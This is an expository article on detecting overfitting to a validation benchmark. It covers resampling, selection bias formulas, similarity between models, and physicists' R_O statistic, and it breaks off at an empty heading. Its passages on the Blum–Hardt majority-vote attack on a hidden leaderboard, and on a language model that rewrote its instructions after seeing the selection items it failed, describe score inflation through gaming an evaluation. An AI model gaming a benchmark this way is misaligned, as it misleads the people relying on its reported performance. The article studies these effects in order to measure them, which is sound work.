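# Detecting overfitting to a validation benchmark with resampling statistics

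## What benchmark overfitting is and what resampling can reveal

Benchmark overfitting occurs when people choose the model that scores best on a fixed set of questions, and that score overstates how well the model does on other questions of the same kind. A score on a finite set of questions is partly luck, so the best of many scores usually reflects good luck as well as good performance. Statisticians look for this effect by resampling, which means drawing new data sets from existing data, or from a model of its noise, to see how a result varies. Other methods compare the score with results on altered or newly collected questions.

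Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on the team's own examples) to refuse harmful requests. The team saves 20 checkpoints, which are versions of the model from different runs or stages of training. It sends each checkpoint the same 300 harmful prompts and counts the replies that break its policy. It keeps the best checkpoint, which breaks the policy on 9 prompts, a violation rate of 3 percent. Real searches can be larger. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama-4 on a public comparison platform before releasing the best one.

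The examples that the team used for fine-tuning are its training data. The 300 prompts are validation data, because the team used their scores to choose between models. Together with the rule for scoring each reply, they make up a validation benchmark. Test data are items that played no part in training or in the choice, and the team has none so far. Papers don't always use these names consistently. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. They use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet, since most researchers developed their models on its validation set anyway. The right name depends on how the data are used, so a test set becomes validation data once a team consults it to pick between two models.

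Each prompt is an item, each of the 20 checkpoints is a candidate, and the checkpoint the team kept is the selected model. The judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether a reply counts as a violation. A model's validation error is the share of benchmark items it gets wrong, so in a safety evaluation it is the violation rate, here 3 percent. The true error, which nobody observes directly, is the error to expect on new items from the same source as the benchmark.

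Selection bias is the selected model's true error minus its validation error, averaged over repetitions of the whole search. The average is needed because any one winner may have been lucky or unlucky. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between which candidate looked best on the sample at hand and how the winner of a repeated search would perform on fresh data, and selection bias concerns the latter.

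The validation error is right on average for a checkpoint that the team names in advance. Suppose that all 20 checkpoints have a true violation rate of 5 percent. Each should produce 15 violations on average, but the counts vary, and each checkpoint has about a 6.5 percent chance of producing 9 or fewer. One such count among 20 checkpoints is unsurprising, and the team keeps the checkpoint that produced it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*: each model's score is unbiased, but sorting the scores adds an effect that no single model's standard error captures. They call this effect the winner's curse. Other papers call it the "optimizer's curse" (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026) or "selection induced bias" (*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, 2015). The effect grows with the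 number of candidates and shrinks when the candidates err on the same items.

### Why a bootstrap of one fixed model detects nothing

The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary from one sample to another. An analyst draws items at random from the benchmark, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the old one, then recomputes the statistic and repeats the procedure thousands of times. A selected model's average error over these bootstrap samples always equals its validation error, apart from simulation noise, even if the model has overfitted. Comparing the two is the most obvious way to look for selection bias, but it therefore cannot detect it.

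Suppose a validation set has five items and a model gets items 2 and 5 wrong, so its validation error is 40 percent. A resample consists of five draws with replacement, and each draw picks one of the five items with equal probability, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws.

| Errors in the bootstrap sample | Error rate | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 243 |
| 1 | 20% | 810 |
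| 2 | 40% | 1,080 |
| 3 | 60% | 720 |
| 4 | 80% | 240 |
| 5 | 100% | 32 |

The errors in all these samples add up to 6,250, which is two per sample, or 40 percent again. For any benchmark, the average bootstrap error equals the validation error, because each item appears once on average in a bootstrap sample as large as the original. That average depends only on the recorded answers, so it is the same whether the model was the only candidate or the best of a thousand, and whether its true error is 40 percent or 80. Counting the samples whose error exceeds the validation error can't reveal overfitting either, since that count (992 of 3,125 here) also depends only on the five recorded answers.

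Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, resamples the minutes of commercials in ten half-hours of television. The observed mean was 9.21, and the mean of 10,000 bootstrap means was 9.2076. The difference comes from using 10,000 random samples instead of every possible one, so a significance test on it would only test the random number generator. Hesterberg takes the agreement as a sign that a sample mean is an approximately unbiased estimate of the population mean. This is correct unless the mean was selected for being low, as it is when a model is chosen for its low benchmark error. The bootstrap mean would still agree with the observed mean in that case, because the selection happened before the resampling.

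For a fixed model, the bootstrap does measure the spread of the validation error. The team's checkpoint had 9 violations in 300 prompts, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point. But the resulting interval lies around the validation error, so if selection has lowered that error, it has lowered the whole interval too.

### Four reasons why the selected model may do worse later

Suppose the team deploys its checkpoint and later finds a violation rate of 6 percent. One possible explanation is that the team chose the checkpoint because of a lucky benchmark score. The luck can come from the items, if the benchmark happens to contain few of the prompts that this checkpoint handles badly. It can also come from the measurement, if the checkpoint happened to give acceptable replies in the one run that was scored, or the judge happened to pass some bad ones.

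Such luck inflates the winning score and can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with cross-validation, a method that splits the data into groups, trains on all groups but one, measures the error on the group left out, and averages over the groups. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each and used four groups, so each model was trained on 48 cases and tested on the other 16. They then adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. On average that error kept falling, while the true error fell for some 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted the settings to accidents of the 64 cases. They found the same pattern in a real data set on heart disease. A classifier with a separate adjustable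 scale for each of its 13 inputs got a better selection score than one with a single scale, but it misclassified 22.8 percent of the test cases, against 16.7 percent for the simpler classifier.

One of these harms can occur without the other. A team whose 20 checkpoints are equally good loses nothing by keeping the one with the luckiest score, but it will report a violation rate that is too low. Selection bias measures this error in the reported rate.

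Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If some of the 300 prompts were in the fine-tuning examples, each paired with a refusal, a checkpoint may refuse those prompts and still comply with similar ones. Contamination can lower validation error even when there is only one candidate and no selection takes place. Resampling cannot detect it because the resamples are drawn from the same contaminated items.

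A distribution shift is a difference between two data sets that changes a model's error even if the model has not overfitted. Real users may write longer or more devious requests than those in the benchmark, and every checkpoint, including the 19 that the team discarded, would then do worse in deployment. Recht and colleagues found that such shifts are hard to avoid even when researchers try. They repeated the original procedure for building ImageNet as closely as they could, and accuracy on the new images was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the best models led the weaker ones by more on the new images than on the old. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the drop.

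The remaining possibility is that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Social scientists would say it lacks construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe as having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon. Their review of 445 language-model benchmarks found recurring patterns in tasks and scoring that undermine the claims people base on them. The problem looks serious for safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that benchmarks with the same stated safety concept often rank the models quite differently. A checkpoint with the lowest violation rate on one refusal benchmark may therefore be mediocre on another. Validation error can equal true error even when a benchmark has this problem. The checkpoint may violate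 the policy on 3 percent of all prompts from the benchmark's source, just as the benchmark estimates, while the source omits the requests that cause trouble. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly while covering its target badly.

Resampling the validation scores addresses only luck in the selection, not the other three causes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which accounts for the sampling of tasks but not for the biases that contamination or selective reporting can add. A clean result from a resampling test therefore does not mean that the checkpoint will keep its 3 percent in deployment.

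### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

Two error rates measured on different items or occasions rarely match exactly, so a team needs to judge whether a gap is larger than noise would produce. The usual method starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that noise alone explains the gap. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

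Suppose the team writes 100 new prompts and takes as its null hypothesis that the checkpoint's true violation rate is 3 percent. It observes 7 violations. At a true rate of 3 percent, 100 prompts yield 7 or more violations about 3.1 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.031 and the team rejects the null hypothesis at the customary threshold of 0.05. This example is simplified, because the 3 percent is itself an estimate from 300 prompts and a proper comparison allows for the noise in both numbers. A small p-value also doesn't identify the cause, since either harder prompts or a lucky selection could produce one.

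Resampling can also supply the p-value when no formula is available, provided that it simulates the null hypothesis. In Hesterberg's television data, basic channels averaged 2.34 minutes more commercials per half-hour than extended channels. If the type of channel made no difference, the labels "basic" and "extended" would be arbitrary, so Hesterberg shuffled them thousands of times and recomputed the difference. A gap of 2.34 or more appeared in 0.5% of the shuffles. The shuffled differences spread around zero, the value under the null hypothesis, whereas bootstrap differences spread around the observed 2.34. A bootstrap of the selected model's error likewise doesn't simulate a null hypothesis, so it cannot serve as a test for overfitting.

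Power is the probability that a test detects overfitting of a given size when it is there. If the checkpoint's true violation rate is 6 percent, double its validation error, a test with 100 new prompts has a power of only 39 percent, because the team needs at least 7 violations to reject the null hypothesis. With 300 new prompts, the threshold is 15 violations and the power is 80 percent. A result of "no significant difference" from the smaller test is therefore weak evidence against overfitting.

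### What a useful comparison has to change

Bootstrapping one fixed model's results does not change the recorded replies, the choice of the winner, or the wording of the items. To detect overfitting, a comparison must change at least one of these or add new items.

The easiest change is to repeat the noisy measurement. The team asks the selected checkpoint for new replies to the same 300 prompts and has the judge score them again. Suppose the checkpoint always refuses 270 of the prompts and breaks the policy half the time on each of the other 30. It then averages 15 violations, or 5 percent. If the run that got it selected happened to show 9, a second run will show about 15, and the difference is luck in the measurement. Repeating the measurement can't detect luck in the choice of prompts. If the replies are deterministic and the judge is a fixed program, the second run will return the same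 9 violations even if the choice of prompts was lucky.

Repeating the selection addresses luck in the items. Cawley and Talbot insist that model selection is part of fitting a model and must be performed afresh on every new sample. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook section on choosing input variables, gives the reason: resampling cannot measure the effect of a selection step that is not repeated in each resample. Suppose the five-item benchmark has a second candidate that gets items 1, 3 and 4 wrong, a validation error of 60 percent. If we pick the winner anew in every bootstrap sample, its error in that sample averages about 30 percent. The same winners average about 46 percent on the original five items, which here stand in for the wider source. The gap is more than 16 percentage points, whereas it was always zero for one fixed model. It is so large because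 the benchmark is tiny and the two candidates never err on the same item, and it is a rough estimate at best. It also describes the average effect of selection, so we cannot use it to determine whether this particular winner was lucky.

A variant is similar to cross-validation. The team picks the checkpoint that scores best on 150 of its prompts, tests it on the other 150, and repeats this for many random splits. The team doesn't need to retrain anything, since the checkpoints already exist.

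Both versions require a score matrix, a table of individual scores with one row per item and one column per candidate. A team that kept only the winner's results cannot repeat the selection. Resampling is also limited when the search was adaptive, meaning that earlier benchmark scores influenced which candidates the team built next. If the benchmark had contained different prompts, the team might have trained different checkpoints after the fifth or sixth, and resampling the finished table cannot recreate them. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to a finished search with a fixed shortlist, and Yang and Chen exclude candidates generated in response to benchmark feedback.

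Altering the items can reveal problems that the score matrix doesn't show. The team rewrites each prompt to change the wording while keeping the request and the correct way to score the reply the same. A checkpoint that learned to refuse particular sentences, through contamination or a long search on those sentences, should do worse on the rewritten ones. This method can't detect luck in the choice of topics, because the topics stay the same. Rewriting can also make prompts harder for every model, so a drop in the selected checkpoint's score means little until the team compares it with the drop for models that were not involved in the search.

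New items, drawn from the same source and kept out of both training and selection, give the most direct evidence, because the error on them estimates the true error itself. They can expose luck in the selection, contamination and the effects of an adaptive search together. The difficulty is in the words "the same source". Recht and colleagues split the gap between two test sets into three parts, which read as follows when rearranged to match the definition of selection bias:

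error on new items − validation error
= (true error − validation error)
+ (true error on the new source − true error on the original source)
+ (error on new items − true error on the new source)

The first bracket is the overfitting, the second is the distribution shift, and the third is the sampling noise of the new items. The noise shrinks as items are added. With 10,000 new images, Recht and colleagues could put it at one percentage point or less, too little to explain the drops they found. Overfitting and distribution shift are harder to tell apart, and they saw no clear way to do it with a single model, so they scored a wide range of models on the new images. The team would likewise need to run some of the discarded checkpoints, or the model from before fine-tuning, on the new prompts. If all of them get worse by about the same amount, harder prompts are the likelier explanation. An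 extra drop in the selected checkpoint alone would point to overfitting.

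## Recording the search and calculating the expected bias

A team can make most of these comparisons only if it kept more than the winner's score. The other records are easy to save during the search, but some cannot be recreated afterwards.

### What to record during the search

| Record | What it contains | What the team cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score matrix | Every candidate's result on every item, with the replies themselves | Measure how similar the candidates' errors are, or repeat the selection on resampled items |
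| Discarded candidates | Every model that received a score, including abandoned runs, with its weights | Count the candidates, or check whether new items are harder for all of them |
| Selection rule | The criterion, any side conditions and the way of breaking ties | Make the same choice again inside a resample |
| Random seeds | Seeds for training, for sampling replies and for the judge, with software versions | Recreate the scored run |
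| Order of the search | The dates on which the team built and scored each candidate | Tell a list fixed in advance from an adaptive search |
| Who saw which scores | The people and programs that received scores or failed items, and when | Confirm that supposedly new items played no part in the search |

The most important record is the score matrix, which has 6,000 entries for the team's 20 checkpoints and 300 prompts. The 20 column averages are enough to identify the winner, but they don't show whether two checkpoints failed on the same prompts. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) presents a bootstrap correction for the winning score that uses the predictions of every configuration tried.

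Selection rules are often more complicated than "lowest violation rate". Suppose the team also required each checkpoint to answer at least 95 percent of a set of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything never breaks the policy. The records then need to include the scores on the harmless requests. Without them, an analyst would let overcautious checkpoints win some of the resamples and would estimate the bias of a search that the team never ran. A program can't repeat the selection if somebody picked the winner based on an impression from a few replies.

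A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. If the team records the seeds and software versions, it can reproduce the winner's 9 violations, then vary only the seed for sampling replies and see how much the count changes. Without these records, the team couldn't tell whether a different count on a second run came from luck or from an update to the judge. Five training runs that differ only in their seed count as five candidates if the team keeps the best of them.

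The last two records show whether the search was adaptive. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes adaptive search in machine-learning competitions, where participants use their scores on hidden data to design their next entry, which then depends on those data. Researchers in the empirical sciences also search adaptively when they choose an analysis after looking at their data, which the statisticians Gelman and Loken call a garden of forking paths (cited in Google Research's *The reusable holdout*, 2015).

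Programs that see scores count as part of the search, just as people do. In the exploratory runs of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a language model rewrote its own instructions after seeing four questions it had got wrong. Those questions came from the same set used to choose which rewrite to keep. A log of scores alone would not show that the model had seen the questions.

### The bias when all candidates are equally good

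Tsamardinos and colleagues list four things that affect the size of the bias: the number of candidates, the correlation between their scores, the number of items, and how much better the best candidate truly is than the others. In the simplest case, the scores are uncorrelated and the candidates are equally good.

For a candidate chosen in advance with true error p, the standard error of its validation error on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculate that estimating one model's error to within a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, can take about 10,000 items. They warn that this confidence does not extend to a group of models. If 20 intervals each have an independent 5 percent chance of missing their model's true error, the chance that at least one misses is 64 percent. Selecting the candidate with the lowest validation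 error then favors those whose error was underestimated.

The direction of the bias is certain. In every repetition of the search, the lowest score is no higher than the score of the truly best candidate, so the average lowest score cannot be higher than that candidate's true error. To calculate the size, treat each score as the true error p plus the standard error times a draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. With K equally good candidates, the lowest score falls below p by the standard error times the largest of K such draws, on average. The winner's true error is still p, whichever candidate wins. Therefore

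selection bias = √(p(1 − p)/n) × M(K),

where M(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The probability that all K draws lie below a value x is the K-th power of the probability that one does, and a computer can average over that distribution to find M(K).

For very large K, the expected maximum of K draws is approximately √(2 ln K). This is because the chance that one draw exceeds a large x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), and about one draw in K exceeds x when that chance is 1/K. The approximation is poor for searches of ordinary size. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of four candidates, for which the approximation is 1.67 and the correct value is 1.03.

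Suppose all the checkpoints have a true violation rate of 10 percent and the benchmark has 300 prompts. The standard error of each checkpoint's measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 1.73 percentage points. The table shows the expected measured violation rate of the best-scoring checkpoint. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.75 between the checkpoints' scores.

| Candidates | M(K) | √(2 ln K) | Best score, independent candidates | Best score, correlation 0.75 |
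|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.4% | 7.2% |

With 20 independent checkpoints, the team should expect to report a rate of about 6.8 percent for a model that actually breaks the policy 10 percent of the time. Most of the bias arises within the first 20 candidates, and going from 20 to 100 adds only about 1.1 percentage points. Halving the bias takes four times as many prompts.

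The normal curve only approximates counts of violations. An exact calculation for 20 candidates gives 6.9 percent instead of 6.8, and for 1,000 candidates the figure in the table is about half a percentage point too low. The error also grows when violations are rare. In the original example, where every checkpoint had a true rate of 5 percent, the exact expected best score is 2.8 percent, so luck alone would account for the winning checkpoint's 3 percent.

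### Similar candidates and real differences in quality

Checkpoints from the same base model tend to fail on the same prompts. If the benchmark happens to contain few difficult prompts, all their scores improve together. This shared luck doesn't help any checkpoint beat the others, and it averages out over repetitions of the search, so only the luck separate to each checkpoint contributes to the bias. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the separate part is √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. At a correlation of 0.75 this factor is one half, so the expected bias for 20 checkpoints falls from 3.2 points to 1.6, the same reduction the team would get from four times as many prompts.

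The team can estimate the separate part from its score matrix by counting the prompts on which two checkpoints got different results. If equally good candidates disagree on a share d of the items, the selection bias is about M(K) × √(d/(2n)). In the example, a correlation of 0.75 means two checkpoints disagree on 4.5 percent of the 300 prompts (13 or 14 prompts), whereas independent checkpoints would disagree on 18 percent.

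*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 ImageNet classifiers by counting how often both models in a pair were right or both were wrong. Pairs agreed in this way on 85 percent of images on average, compared with 62 percent for models with the same accuracies and independent errors. All 66 models were right on 27.8 percent of the images and all were wrong on 4.7 percent. If every model is assumed to have the average error rate of 24.4 percent, the 85 percent agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the selection bias by roughly a third.

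They found the same pattern when a program searched for network designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Twenty randomly chosen designs from that search had an average accuracy of 96.8 percent and agreed on 97.5 percent of images. Models this accurate would agree on about 94 percent even if their errors were independent, so the correlation is again about 0.6. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without this baseline, especially in safety evaluations, where most checkpoints pass most prompts.

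Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping the chance that any score was off by more than one percentage point below 5 percent. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity between models, allows 257,397 models as long as researchers choose them without looking at the scores. Accounting for the similarity of pairs allows about four times as many. The numbers are large because one point is more than five standard errors with 50,000 images. With the team's 300 prompts, one point is little more than half a standard error, so a single checkpoint's score can easily be off by that much.

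Real differences in quality also reduce the bias. If one checkpoint is far better than the rest, it wins with or without luck, and its score is then almost unbiased. Adding 80 hopeless checkpoints to the search would change nothing, although it would raise K from 20 to 100. In less clear-cut cases, the winner's lead is partly quality and partly luck. If the candidates' true errors vary with standard deviation s, and the separate noise in their scores has standard deviation e, the model in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives

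selection bias = M(K) × e²/√(s² + e²).

When s is zero, this is the earlier formula. Suppose the 20 checkpoints have independent scores and their true rates vary around 10 percent with a standard deviation of 1.73 points, the same as the noise. The winner then scores 5.4 percent on average and has an average true rate of 7.7 percent. The winner is better than the average checkpoint, but half of its apparent lead is luck, and the bias is 2.3 points instead of 3.2.

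The same work tested this model using language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each test picked the rewrite that scored best on a small set of items, then measured its lead over the other rewrites again on different items. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted share of the lead that survived differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The prediction's inputs came from the same data, so this result supports the form of the model but doesn't show that a team could forecast its bias in advance. With 16 items, between 1 and 51 percent of the measured lead survived.

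### When earlier scores shape later candidates

All these formulas assume that the benchmark scores didn't influence which candidates the team built. Without that assumption the bias can be much larger. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a competition in which every question has a hidden yes-or-no answer and participants learn only their overall score:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note the score of each.
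2. Discard every list that got more than half of the answers wrong.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

With 4,000 questions, each remaining list is right on about 50.6 percent on average, by luck. A single such list is useless, but the vote combines hundreds of these slight advantages, and the errors largely cancel because the lists are independent. The next table gives approximate figures for the vote and for keeping the best single list. The true accuracy is 50 percent in every case because nobody has learned anything about the subject.

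| Random lists | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 questions and based the public score on 4,000 of them. The final list scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and about 50 percent on the other 8,000. An analyst who saw only the final list and the number of submissions might apply the formula for 1,001 candidates and expect a bias of 2.6 points, but the actual bias is 11 points. The formula underestimates the bias because the attacker built the final list from all the earlier scores.

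The expected largest error among k fixed candidates grows in proportion to √(ln k/n), while the bias from an attack that combines k scores in one candidate grows in proportion to √(k/n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that the worst-case bias is smaller when each question has more possible answers. The attack doesn't apply directly to a refusal benchmark, where the right response to a harmful prompt is already known. But a team that merges checkpoints, or mixes their training data, according to their benchmark scores also combines many scores in one candidate.

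Ordinary searches seem to cause much less overfitting than the attack. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, whose participants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same hidden data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. One possible reason, offered by Blum and Hardt, is that participants learn very little from each submission if they use its score only to check whether it clearly beats the previous best. Deliberate limits on reuse build on the same idea.

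Small benchmarks offer less protection against overfitting. In a pre-registered study, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* let language models propose four new instructions per round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. For instructions adopted in the first round, the normal model fitted well on average. With 16 items, it predicted that the measured gain would be 9.0 points too high, and the observed excess was 9.1. When a later instruction replaced one that had already been selected, the measured gain was too high by only 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7, possibly because the current instruction already had a lucky score that its challengers had to beat. The inflation still accumulated over the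 rounds, so neither the formula for fixed candidates nor the worst case gives the correct bias for such a search.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

After a long adaptive search, perhaps nobody knows how many models people tried or what they learned from the scores. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, avoid reconstructing the search by measuring how much information it takes to describe the resulting model. They imagine a referee who knows everything humanity knew when the test set was created but nothing discovered since, like the man in the story who sleeps for twenty years. A model's description length is the fewest bits that would let this referee reproduce it.

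There are at most 2^b descriptions of b bits. Because the referee knows nothing about the test set, the models these descriptions lead to are fixed before the test set exists, however adaptive the real search was. This is equivalent to choosing among K = 2^b fixed candidates, so √(2 ln K) becomes √(2 ln 2 × b), or about 1.18 × √b. Arora and Zhang add some bits to b so that the bound holds with 95 percent probability, then multiply the resulting factor by the standard error.

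The count covers whatever the referee could not already know. "Train with momentum 0.9" takes few bits, since momentum was familiar before 2012, when the ImageNet test data appeared. Batch normalization, a later technique that rescales the signals inside a network, needs a full definition, which takes about 100 bits. The millions of trained weights add no bits, because the referee retrains the network from a random start and should get a similar result from most starting points. The count is therefore in the hundreds of bits rather than the millions.

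Arora and Zhang applied the method to two well-known networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, whose validation errors were 4.49 and 5.29 percent. An error here means that the right label is not among the network's five best guesses. The percentages in the table are upper bounds on the true error.

| Counting method | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-264 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character, referee knows AlexNet | 426 bits, 7.39% | 362 bits, 8.08% |
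| 10 bits per word, referee knows AlexNet | 556 bits, 7.89% | 454 bits, 8.47% |
| 1 bit per character, referee doesn't know AlexNet | 729 bits, 8.49% | 741 bits, 9.55% |
| 10 bits per word, referee doesn't know AlexNet | 1,032 bits, 9.49% | 980 bits, 10.35% |

The table also shows the main objection, that the description length is a judgement. The count for ResNet-152 more than doubles depending on how one measures English and whether the referee has heard of AlexNet, an influential earlier network. Arora and Zhang argue that the referee is allowed to know about it, because its creators developed it on an older version of the data and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began. The bit rates for English are also assumptions. One bit per character is their guess for technical prose, and ten bits per word assumes that a vocabulary of 875 words is enough. Nobody can test whether a researcher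 from 2012 would have understood the description.

Even so, the conclusion doesn't depend much on these choices. Doubling the count raises the margin above the validation error by only about half, and none of the eight bounds is much above 10 percent. The bounds rule out severe overfitting on ImageNet if one accepts the descriptions, but they cannot detect mild overfitting, because an upper bound of 7.39 percent is compatible with a true error of 4.49 percent.

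The method depends on having as many as 50,000 images. For a checkpoint with 9 violations in 300 prompts and a description of 400 bits, the same formula gives an upper limit on the violation rate of at least 50 percent. A base model that existed before the team wrote its prompts would add no bits to the description, since the referee would already know it, but the description of the fine-tuning would have to be extremely short for the bound to be useful.

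### Choosing the question

An inflated score and a bad choice of model are separate problems, and a team should decide which one it is testing for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true values from the gap between that estimate and the value of the truly best option. It treats regret, the loss from not picking the best option, separately.

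In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints whose true violation rates vary around 10 percent, the winner scores 5.4 percent on average, but its true rate averages 7.7 percent. The best checkpoint in the group has an average true rate of 6.8 percent. If the team publishes the winner's score as its violation rate, it will understate the true rate by 2.3 points on average.

If it only wants the best available checkpoint, the relevant error is choosing the wrong one, which loses 0.9 points on average. Correcting the winning score does not reduce that loss. *Valuing Winners* predicts that the ordinary uncorrected estimates should do well at picking the best option, since they use all the data to choose. Setting aside half of the prompts to get an unbiased score would leave fewer for the choice and make a mistake more likely.

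A team deciding whether to release the model has a third question, which is whether the model fails to meet a required limit. To answer it, the team needs an estimate of the winner's true rate with a margin of error that accounts for the selection. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a method for calculating such margins that works even when the candidates' scores depend on each other in unknown ways. If the limit is 7 percent, the winner's score of 5.4 percent is below it, but under the example's assumptions a checkpoint with that score has about a 72 percent chance of a true rate above the limit. If the limit is 12 percent, the chance is less than one in a thousand, and the team could release the model even though its score is optimistic.

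## Measuring the same items again

A team can check for luck in the measurement by running the selected model again on the same items. The NNPDF collaboration, a group of particle physicists who use neural networks to study the structure of the proton, has a statistic for this kind of check, called R_O. It compares a network's error on the noisy data used to select it with its error on the same data points with different noise.

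### How the collaboration fits the proton

A proton is made of quarks and gluons, and its parton distributions describe how the quarks and gluons share its momentum. Physicists can't calculate these distributions from first principles, so they fit curves to the results of collision experiments. The NNPDF4.0 fit uses about 4,600 data points and a neural network with about 800 adjustable parameters.

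Chi-squared, or χ², measures the error. For each data point, it takes the difference between the measured and predicted values, divides it by the measurement's uncertainty and squares the result. The average over all points is the χ² per point. The full version also allows for errors that several points share, for instance because an experiment misjudged its beam intensity. A perfectly correct prediction has a χ² per point of about 1, since measurements typically miss the truth by about one uncertainty.

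To estimate the curves' uncertainty, the physicists create replicas of the data. Each replica contains every measured value with random noise added, scaled to the experimental uncertainties. Unlike the bootstrap, this method resamples from a model of the noise. The physicists train a separate network on each of 100 to 1,000 replicas, and the spread of the resulting curves gives the uncertainty.

For each replica, a program randomly assigns 75 percent of the points in every data set to training and 25 percent to validation. It adjusts the network to reduce χ² on the training points, stops when χ² on the validation points no longer improves, and keeps the version with the lowest validation χ². *Hyperparameter Optimisation in Deep Learning from Ensemble Methods* (Cruz-Martinez, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) lists a maximum of 17,000 passes through the data for NNPDF4.0. The program uses the validation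 points to choose among the networks produced after each pass, much as the team used the 300 prompts to choose among its 20 checkpoints.

### The formula

Ball, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Response to "Parton distributions need representative sampling"*, define R_O for the network trained on replica k. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the network's χ² on the validation points of its own replica.
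2. Keep the network and the list of validation points, but take the noisy values from each of the N replicas in turn. Compute χ² each time and average the results.
3. Subtract the average from the first number.

In symbols, with T⁽ᵏ⁾ for the network's predictions and F⁽ᵏ⁾ for the values in replica k,

R_O = χ²_val[T⁽ᵏ⁾, F⁽ᵏ⁾] − (1/N) Σ χ²_val[T⁽ᵏ⁾, F⁽ʲ⁾], summed over all replicas j.

The validation points have to stay the same so that only the noise changes. Each replica has its own random split, so using another replica's split in the second step would include points on which the network had trained. The points in that split could also be harder or easier to fit.

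Suppose one validation point has a measured value of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and added noise changes the value to 11, 9 and 10 in three replicas. The table compares networks that ignore the noise with networks whose predictions move halfway towards the noisy values.

| Value in the replica | Prediction, noise ignored | R_O | Prediction, noise half followed | R_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | +0.33 | 10.5 | −0.67 |
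| 9 | 10 | +0.33 | 9.5 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.67 | 10 | −0.67 |
| Average | | 0 | | −0.67 |

In the first row, the network that half follows the noise has an error of 0.25 on its own replica. Its errors on the three replicas are 0.25, 2.25 and 0.25, which average 0.92, so R_O is 0.25 − 0.92 = −0.67. If R_O averaged over the networks is negative, the networks fit their own noise better than other noise of the same kind. That advantage would disappear on a new measurement, so it is overfitting. One replica isn't enough to detect it, because even a network that ignores the noise can have a positive or negative R_O, as that column shows. Only the average over those networks is zero.

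If the errors of different points are independent, the average R_O is −2 times the covariance between the added noise and the prediction, both in units of the uncertainty. An R_O of −0.027 then means that when the noise raises a validation point by one uncertainty, the prediction for that point rises by about 0.014 uncertainties.

The predictions follow noise in the validation points, even though the network never trained on them, for two reasons. First, the stopping rule picks the version of the network that happens to fit that noise. Second, the training and validation points share some errors. If a replica shifts a whole data set upwards, the training and validation points move together, so a network that learns the shift from the training points will also fit the validation points.

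### The results and the "three sigma" claim

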